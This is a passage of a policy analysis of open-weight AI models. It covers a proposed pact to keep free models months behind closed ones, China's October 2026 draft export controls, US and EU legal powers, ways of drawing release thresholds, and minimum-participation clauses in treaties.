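Another argument for open weights is that researchers can examine and modify the model, and find flaws that its developer missed or doesn't want to discuss. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The letter warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. A pact could let approved researchers study closed models, but somebody would have to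 choose them, and a developer might not want its harshest critics included.

The argument about defence is the hardest to judge. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders of computer networks need models that are just as good. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to only a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers caught up. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running older open-weight models on the same software. The institute concludes that restricting access to Mythos did not prevent others from having similar abilities.

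That conclusion may be too strong, because Vidoc and Aisle searched programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than deciding where to look. GPT-6 Astra also scored about twice as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro in the cyber tests of November 2026. But if several weaker models working together can match a stronger one, the measured lag overstates how long a closed model's abilities stay exclusive, and access to that model is worth less to a state than its scores suggest.

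Withholding a model can also leave some defenders without help. A bank or power company in a member state could use the closed model, while one elsewhere would have to rely on free models. GLM-5.2 gave such defenders a strong tool for finding flaws in their own systems, but it was also available to the hackers who were trying to remove its safeguards.

Many of the letter's signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the processors that the models run on, cloud companies rent out those processors, and start-ups save on API fees. Interconnects AI, which publishes Lambert's sceptical work on distillation, also signed. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and closed developers have financial interests too.

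### The closed developers' replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). He added that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal.

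Amodei fears that criminals or terrorists could use the most capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than America's. He has also argued that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), instead of a ban he wants export controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

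OpenAI took a position between Anthropic's and the letter's. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but that America needed a national framework for testing new models quickly and getting the best tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI hadn't explained how open models would fit into such a framework. Its staff were also divided, or at least wanted more than the letter offered. On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

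David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected to a testing agency. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares it to the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such delay. His objection has some merit for open weights. If American developers had to wait three months for a test and Chinese developers didn't, the best free models would be even more likely to come from China, and the lag would be no longer.

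The letter's signatories and Amodei agree that open weights carry risks but disagree about when to act on them. The signatories call for protections against "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with open weights because nobody can recall them.

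## Can governments bind their developers, so that fewer parties need to sign?

A government with legal power over its developers can promise restraint on behalf of all of them. In July 2026, two governments could have signed a six-month pact in place of the six companies it needed. China has since proposed export rules that would help it keep such a promise, but it plans to approve open releases automatically. The United States has no comparable rule, and President Trump rejects global regulation of AI.

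### Two signatures instead of six

The six companies were Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax in China, and Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States. A negotiator would also have wanted Xiaomi and Alibaba to sign, in case either caught up. China's signature would have covered both, along with any Chinese start-up that reached the frontier later. The leading open-weight developer changes so often that covering newcomers may matter more than reducing the number of signatories.

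A pact that needs fewer signatories is also more likely to start. If six companies each have a 90 per cent chance of signing and decide independently, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six sign. For two governments with the same individual chance, the figure is 81 per cent. Governments may be harder to persuade than companies, but two governments would match the six companies' 53 per cent if each were about 73 per cent likely to sign.

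Letting one government decide for all of a country's developers adds little risk, because Moonshot's refusal alone would have made the other Chinese developers' restraint ineffective.

If China had bound its developers in mid-June and nobody else had changed course, the lag at the end of July would have been about five months, long enough for a state that needed three months but not for one that needed six. A longer lag would have depended on American developers too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored as high as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, and in August Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version.

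Governments also have more to gain from a pact than companies do. A company that withholds its weights loses users, while its government may get other states to accept limits on AI in return. The government can compensate the company with contracts or computing power. If a government breaks its promise, everyone will soon know because the weights will be on the internet, whereas a hidden data centre is much harder to find.

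### What China proposed in October

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to a catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001, and in recent years most additions have been methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). But Beijing has also used it for software, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

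The most important item for open weights would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a powerful model. This includes its weights, important copies saved during training, source code, design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A model is covered if it meets any of three tests. The table adds two models to ChinaTalk's October 20 count: Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced four days later, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, whose size comes from the research firm Trivium China (2026).

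| Test | Chinese models that meet it | Chinese models that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None | All; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | All models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi; LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion) |
| In the global top ten on some measure | K3.1 Pro, which led Terminal-Bench 4.0; others depend on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |

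The first two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all of its 2.8 trillion parameters were active, six trillion tokens would be enough.

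The top-ten test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others", as judged by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms, which the ministries don't name. ChinaTalk points out that a high place on one narrow list could be enough, so officials could use this test to include almost any model they were worried about.

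If these rules had been in force in July and China had refused a licence to every model with at least 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 would have stayed private, but GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would still have been freely available. The lag would have been 4.9 months instead of 1.7. To lengthen it further, China would have had to use the top-ten test against Z.ai and others.

### "Important data" is a separate test

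Accounts of the draft differ on how training data affects which models are covered. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the rule would cover models that are trained on "important data" and also either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. On that reading, Moonshot could avoid the rule by not training on such data.

The law firms that summarised the draft's annex read it differently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists models trained on important data separately from models that meet one of the three tests. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, confirms that the three tests are alternatives and that the data rule has its own exceptions. The data rule doesn't apply if the important data is lawfully public. It also doesn't apply if that data makes up at most 0.1 per cent of the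 training data, doesn't substantially improve research on core technology in its field, and doesn't reappear in the model's output, provided the developer takes the necessary security measures. These exceptions don't exempt a model from the three tests, so Kimi K3 would need a licence because of its size, whatever Moonshot trained it on.

Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. China also has a more sensitive category, "core data". The draft would ban the export of models that developers train on core data and then offer as a service.

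### How the same model could leave China

The commerce ministry explained how it would apply the rules in a set of answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). What matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. For a model that needs a licence, this gives the following results:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
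| --- | --- |
| Through an API, website or app | No licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No licence needed |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, which may be automatic |
| By receiving the weights as a customer | Licence needed |
| By downloading published weights | Automatic licence for the release; no control once the weights are public |

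A developer that stopped publishing weights could therefore keep selling API access abroad without asking permission. That would make it easier for a Chinese company to join a pact, because it could still earn money from foreign customers.

The last row matters most for an access bargain. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source and promises that companies can export almost as soon as they file. The rules don't cover technology that is already public. A new model's weights aren't public before release, so the first release would need the automatic licence, but later downloads wouldn't. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

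It is unclear how automatic the licences would be. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was uncertain what the fast process would mean in practice. Colville also thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals to run the strongest Chinese models on foreign cloud services.

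Companies may also look for ways around the rules. The ministry's test depends on whether technology leaves China, so a Chinese company that trained a model entirely in a foreign data centre might argue that it had exported nothing. Moving the company abroad would help less. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence under the new rules.

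### Registration, and what companies released

One part of the proposal took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must do so until the final catalogue replaces this requirement. It also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete. Unlike a licence, registration is mainly a way for the government to learn what companies are exporting. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included such a system.

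According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies must state an export's recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These details suit a sale better than a release to the whole world. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

At least two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* attributes this to an October 22 report by a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. The account didn't name the models or other technology involved. DeepSeek had no model with 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of another test, or just to be safe.

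Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative. By November 5, nearly three weeks after registration took effect, Moonshot had published the weights of this model, which is well above the proposed size limit. It had announced its plans in October, so the government had time to object. If Beijing had already decided to keep the strongest open models in the country, this was the obvious one to stop.

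The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. On December 1, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still said the ministries were expected to settle the scope after the comment period. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described the rules as a proposal. These articles are weak evidence, since law firms often post articles weeks after writing them.

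### Is Beijing closing its models?

The draft alarmed companies that rely on Chinese models, and it can plausibly be read as a first step towards closing those models. The size test covers Moonshot's strongest models, and developers are building larger ones. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance".

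Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues instead that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so. Events so far fit this reading better. The government kept an easy route for open releases, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after the proposal. Official media also continued to celebrate open models, as they had in July, when 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) hailed Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model. On November 21, after the consultation, a state-run site published 唐's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态（大数据观察·智能经济新形态）* (2026), whose headline credits Chinese models with leading the global open-source ecosystem.

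Xi Jinping's position leaves room for either allowing or restricting open weights. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to the need for security and control, and ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase about openness also comes from a 2017 Chinese plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control.

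Webster also thinks Beijing could already stop a release, by legal or other means. If he is right, the new rules mainly add a procedure. Officials would learn of each release in advance, have written criteria for judging it, and be able to refuse a licence without needing an ad hoc reason. China could then join a pact by keeping most of the system and ending automatic licences for models above the agreed level.

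Beijing may not want to stop its developers from publishing weights. Webster writes that open models bring China goodwill and possible customers for its cloud services, help its start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American models. Publishing weights also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change Beijing's mind, because it already monitors the internet closely. It seems more plausible to him that a cyber threat to Chinese interests would.

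China might also withhold weights to make its own offers to other states more attractive. Its commerce ministry promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. This resembles an access bargain and is just as vulnerable to free models, although members might also receive training methods or source code that developers don't publish. To make membership worth more, China could keep its strongest models for its partners, which would lengthen the lag but might draw states away from an American-led bargain.

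Chinese commentators describe the proposal in more defensive terms. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor, says that updating the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. Another analyst quoted there, Zhao Qiuyan, calls the AI rules a new way to prevent proliferation. An access bargain depends more on preventing proliferation than on preventing cherry-picking, but refusing a licence for either reason has the same effect on the lag.

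### What American law could do

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it can restrict a closed model quickly. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's 深圳市商务发展促进中心, describes the order as a ban on foreign parties using the two models.

Open weights are harder to restrict under the same law, because American export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can get freely. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure China later chose. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The US government would probably need a new rule or an act of Congress that covered publishing weights to bind Meta, Nvidia and newcomers such as Thinking Machines.

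Such a law could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. People can't read weights as they read code, so it isn't clear how a court would treat them. A narrow rule for models with proven dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one meant to make access to closed models more valuable.

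The administration shows little interest in either. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, and the reported terms of the September accord don't limit such releases. At the APEC summit of Pacific-rim governments, Trump rejected global regulation of AI. The United States would therefore have to change its policy as well as its law before it could sign.

### Mistral and the European Union

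Mistral would matter more if the Chinese developers withheld their models, because its Large 4 could then be among the best free models left.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over open models than American law gives the US government. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and such models don't get the exemptions that other open-source models do. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it considers this necessary, and can fine a company that refuses. To keep a model's weights from spreading, the Commission would have to act before they are released.

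These powers exist to enforce the Act and reduce risks within the EU. The Commission couldn't easily use them against a safe model just because its release would weaken an access bargain. The EU would need a new law or Mistral's consent to stop such a release. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but fining a Chinese developer with no business there would have little effect.

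### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

After Trump met Xi in September, Washington announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Officials could use the incident channel to warn each other about a dangerous open-weight model, but agreeing to report incidents doesn't commit either government to limit, or even discuss, the release of weights.

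When China's commerce ministry published the draft catalogue, it said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. The same statement promised to make open releases easy, even though open weights are the easiest way for the technology to spread. The ministry may have been referring only to the most dangerous tools, such as AI that writes malicious code, whose export it proposed to ban.

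The two governments could therefore start with a narrower agreement than a general pact on strong models. They could agree to stop their developers from publishing models that give substantial help with attacks on power grids or the creation of dangerous viruses. Neither government would gain much by letting its companies release such a model, since criminals could use it against both countries.

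The United States and China could also share information before a release. In July, American and British government testers examined the cyber abilities of leading Chinese models and, Webster reports, found them significantly behind. China's registration system could give its officials time to run similar tests before the weights are public and to warn Washington of serious problems. For China to get the same warning about Meta's models, the United States would need an equivalent requirement that developers notify the government. Each side might hesitate to share test results that also showed a rival how to attack it, so they could start by exchanging only the release date and a general level of risk.

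## Which releases should be withheld, and which left free?

A pact doesn't have to cover every open-weight model, because only the best few affect the open-weight lag. Under tiered restraint, developers withhold the weights of models above an agreed line and may publish the rest. For an access bargain, the most useful line is a fixed delay behind the closed frontier. Models with dangerous abilities need a separate line, since they stay dangerous after the delay has passed.

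### What members could still publish

Suppose an access bargain works only if open models trail closed ones by at least three months. Its members can then publish any model that a closed model matched at least three months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months when it came out in June 2026, so Z.ai could have published it on the same day as a member. A closed model first reached Kimi K3's score on June 9, so Moonshot would have had to publish K3 on September 9 instead of July 27, a delay of about six weeks.

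Developers lose more from a longer delay. Under a six-month bargain, Moonshot would have withheld K3 until December 9. It had already announced K3's successor by then, so few programmers would have been excited about the older model.

Developers further behind give up nothing at first. Mistral could sign the three-month pact and carry on as before until one of its models came within three months of the frontier. This is another reason to sign up such companies early, while the loss is still only a possibility. Once a company has trained a frontier model, it can count the users it would give up by withholding the weights.

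Tiers also reduce the temptation to break the pact. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer got 4 if both withheld and 6 if it alone published. Suppose the 4 was for publishing nothing, and that allowing both to publish their lesser models would bring each another 3. Joint restraint is then worth 7 to each, so neither gains by publishing its best model alone. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as long as each developer would still rather publish its best model if its rival did. A company whose lesser models attract nobody would be as tempted as before.

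### Five ways to draw the line

The table applies five possible lines to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as they stood at the end of July 2026. The exploit test measures how well a model writes programs that take advantage of software flaws. TechInformed gives K3's score as 32 per cent and GLM-5.2's as 24 per cent. The 40 per cent line is only an illustration.

| Withhold weights if the model has | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | An easy way round the line |
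| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations or more in training | Free | Free | Distil a stronger model |
| 2 trillion parameters or more | Withheld | Free | Build a slightly smaller model |
| More than 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Withheld | Free | Publish a version that scores 55 |
| 40 per cent or more on the exploit test | Free | Free | Test the model half-heartedly |
| Less than three months' delay behind the closed frontier | Withheld until September 9 | Free | Argue for a test on which the model does badly |

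A big advantage of a training-compute threshold is that developers know before training whether a model will cross it. The US Commerce Department once called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). But K3 rivalled the best closed models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also can't easily check how much compute a model used, because published weights reveal its size but not how long the developer trained it.

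A size limit is hard to cheat because anyone who opens the file can count the parameters. Özcan and colleagues accept size as a rough guide, and note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. But size is a poor guide among strong models. After its July update, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored six points more than the larger V4 Pro.

A leaderboard measures ability more directly, but it lets whoever runs it decide where the line falls. A revised index can move a model across the line overnight. Using rank to set the line causes a further problem, because a company that enters five versions of one model can push its rivals' models out of the top ten, which frees those models for release.

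### Testing for danger

General scores are a poor guide to particular dangers. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models best at hacking averaged 28.5. In separate tests on the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 did not take control in any of 41 tasks, according to TechInformed. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average, with their system-level safeguards switched off. K3's developer was under two months behind on a general index but much further behind at hacking.

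A threshold based on general ability can also be too lenient. It would have let through Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was far behind the best closed models on the general index of November 2026. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't reached users into working attacks on six releases.

Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid both errors, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wants to publish has little reason to look for the cleverest way to make its model misbehave, so somebody independent should run the tests. They should include hostile fine-tuning, since users can do the same once they have the weights. American open models may escape independent testing. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government's voluntary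 review framework leaves them out, but the White House hasn't published the framework, so the report is hard to confirm.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found little cause for alarm, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level. Governments relying on different reports could therefore reach very different decisions about which releases to withhold.

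A fixed delay avoids most of these arguments. The line moves with the frontier, so nobody has to renegotiate it every few months, and the delay can match the lag that member states need. The parties still have to agree on a test and on when the delay starts. If it starts when a closed developer announces a model, a developer could announce early to shorten the wait, or keep its best model in-house and leave open developers waiting. The delay, like the lag, should therefore run from the day member states receive the model.

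A delay eventually allows every model to be released, but a model that helps an amateur make a virus is no safer after six months. A sensible pact would therefore use a delay to protect the value of access, and indefinitely withhold models that tests show have any of the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

Developers can withhold weights from the public and still share them with some people. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting verified researchers download restricted models, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use it without getting the weights. The sandbox suits the strongest models better, because a single careless recipient of a restricted download could let the weights leak.

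### The American rule with a moving floor

For a few months in 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted published weights and any closed model "less powerful" than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Every open release could therefore change which closed models were controlled.

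ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, shows how the second exemption worked. The rule compared the two models by the operations used to train them. If *O* is the number used for the most advanced published model, a closed model needed a licence only from

max(10²⁶, *O*)

upwards. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would become free to export. The reasoning is sound, because there is little point in stopping a company from selling something worse than a free download. But it meant that a single developer could loosen the controls on everybody's closed models.

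Measuring a model's power by its training compute would have caused problems by 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it used too little compute to raise the threshold above which closed models would have needed an export licence. An American company could therefore have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if that model was weaker than K3.

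Companies could also have tried to avoid the line by starting from a published model and counting only the training they added. The rule limited this by exempting derived models only if the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The quarter would have been the higher limit only after somebody published a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

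The protection for publishing was very broad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a clause that nothing in its data-centre guidelines should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could still have published them for anyone to download.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration dropped it two days before the deadline. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials were told not to enforce it, and a formal notice and a replacement were to follow.

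### The added-risk ratchet

The same comparison can loosen restraint on open models. Many people judge a release by its added risk, meaning how much more harm it makes possible than the models anyone can already download. If a free model already explains how to attack a power station, publishing another that explains it equally well may change little. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so the level of risk treated as already present can only rise over time.

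OpenAI's August 2025 study of its gpt-oss models contains both this argument and a safer one. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it gave the model web browsing and rewarded success on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, it used "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models were still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk threshold. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological abilities compared with other open models, but didn't substantially advance what was available.

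The comparison with o3 sets a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what other companies publish. The comparison with other open models would have been easier to pass a year later, because open models had improved by then. OpenAI relied on both, so its decision wasn't a pure case of the ratchet. A company that relied only on the second comparison could keep publishing stronger models for as long as its rivals did.

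Suppose that members of a pact may publish a model only if its danger score is at most 10 points above that of the best free model. The best free model scores 40, so the limit is 50. Member A's model scores 55 and member B's scores 64, so both must withhold.

| Step | Who publishes | Points above the best free model | Best free model afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An uncommitted developer, with a model scoring 50 | 10 | 50 |
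| 2 | Member A, with its model scoring 55 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | Member B, with its model scoring 64 | 9 | 64 |

The uncommitted developer raised the score by 10 points, and two members who obeyed the rule raised it by another 14. If the pact had set a fixed limit of 50, the best free model would have stayed at 50.

Real scores can climb in the same way. CAISI tested several models on CVE-Bench, which measures how well they exploit known software flaws. DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, scored 26.7. The version DeepSeek released that May scored 36.0, gpt-oss scored 42.2 in August, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 in November. A 10-point allowance would have permitted all of these releases, yet the best score among them rose by almost 24 points in ten months. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, scored 65.6, so the open models had closed more than half the gap between R1 and GPT-5.

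One remedy is to compare each new model with those that were public when the pact began. Another is to set thresholds in advance. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed that the government gather evidence on open models and compare it with specified thresholds to decide when to change its policy. Under either remedy, if an outsider publishes a model above the limit, members must still keep theirs private while the outsider gains the users, even though a model that dangerous is already public.

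For the delay line, a pact could instead let members match the best free model but not exceed it. Members' releases could then never shorten the lag, because someone else's model would already have set it. The rule would also make staying out less profitable, because an outsider that published a strong model would soon compete with equally good free models from members. The comparison would have to cover each important use separately, because a model that is equal on average may be much better at one thing. For the most dangerous abilities, a second model could still do harm, for instance if it ran on cheaper machines.

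### Who holds back what

Some companies already withhold the weights of their strongest models and release the rest. On November 16, 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, only through its API and apps. Earlier Qwen flagships had open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*). Meta has similarly released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model but not, so far, those of the stronger Muse Spark.

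Alibaba's decision shows that a leading open-weight developer can accept a tier without a treaty, but it is less clear how much the decision lengthened the lag. By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind the 67.2 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. Withholding Qwen4-Max therefore took nothing away from a state that wanted a free model for that kind of work. On DeepSWE, a software test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, so withholding it might have mattered more there if free models hadn't done as well.

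The reasons for the decision are also unclear. Alibaba may have wanted to sell more access, and Qwen4-Max is large enough to fall under the export rules that China had proposed a month earlier. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, link Chinese developers' recent caution to the proposal's ban on exporting AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. A company that withholds a model for any of these reasons may publish the next one when its reasons change.

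### Removing an ability instead of the whole model

Chinese developers have also tried to make models safer to publish by weakening their cyberattack skills. Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's ability to attack, but kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Z.ai instead reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August.

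Kimi K3 may be an accidental test of leaving hacking examples out of a model's training data. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced requests for help with hacking. The training data would then have contained plenty of programming but few attacks, which could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. Whether Moonshot used Claude's answers this way is disputed. Even if it did, K3's low hacking scores measure only what the model could do as released, not what it could do after further training by a hostile user.

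That depends on how well the removal lasts. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described several techniques as promising but early-stage. One adds defences to the model that resist later tampering, another encrypts the parameters so that only someone with a key can modify them, and "unlearning" tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Leaving the dangerous material out of training has worked better, but even the tenfold gain in resistance cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might stop an amateur but not a government. Users can also give the model the missing documents with their question.

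Removing dangerous material probably suits biology better than hacking. Making a virus takes specialised facts that few ordinary customers need, so a developer can leave them out without making the model much less useful. Attacking software takes the same understanding of code that programmers pay for. A developer that keeps the data on finding flaws has kept half of what an attacker needs, and GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks out of security fixes. Even after Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's attack skills, the model still beat GLM-5.3 on the ExploitGym test. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material was a good balance of cost and effect, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

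A developer that removes a dangerous ability from a model could reasonably publish it, even if it would otherwise have to withhold the model for safety. But removing the ability does little for an access bargain, because hospitals and ministries don't want a model for its attack skills, and network defenders want exactly the skills that Alibaba chose to keep. Even with Moonshot's changes, the release of K3.1 Pro sharply narrowed the gap between the best closed and open models.

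## How do minimum-participation clauses in treaties work?

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until enough parties have joined. Signing is safe because the treaty binds nobody until then. If just enough parties are willing to join, each also knows that the treaty can't take effect without it. Many treaties only count members, while some also require members to account for a minimum share of something, such as emissions or shipping. A similar clause for open weights could bring a pact into force without the one developer whose participation matters.

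### Ten states and a treaty

Suppose ten identical states are considering a treaty to cut pollution. Joining costs a state 3.5 units, and each member's cut is worth 1 unit to every state, whether or not it has joined. With *k* members, each member gains *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gains *k*.

A state that joins gives up 3.5 to make its cut and gets back only 1 from it. Without a minimum-participation clause, each state is better off staying out whatever the others do, so none joins. This is wasteful because each cut would bring the ten states a combined benefit of 10.

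Three members would each gain 3 and pay 3.5, so the smallest group that pays its members is four. Now add a clause under which the treaty starts once four states have joined. If three have signed, the fourth can gain 0.5 by joining or nothing by refusing, so it joins. A fifth state would gain 1.5 as a member but already gets 4 as an outsider, so it stays out. The number in the clause therefore tends to become the number of members:

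| Members required | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders | 65 |

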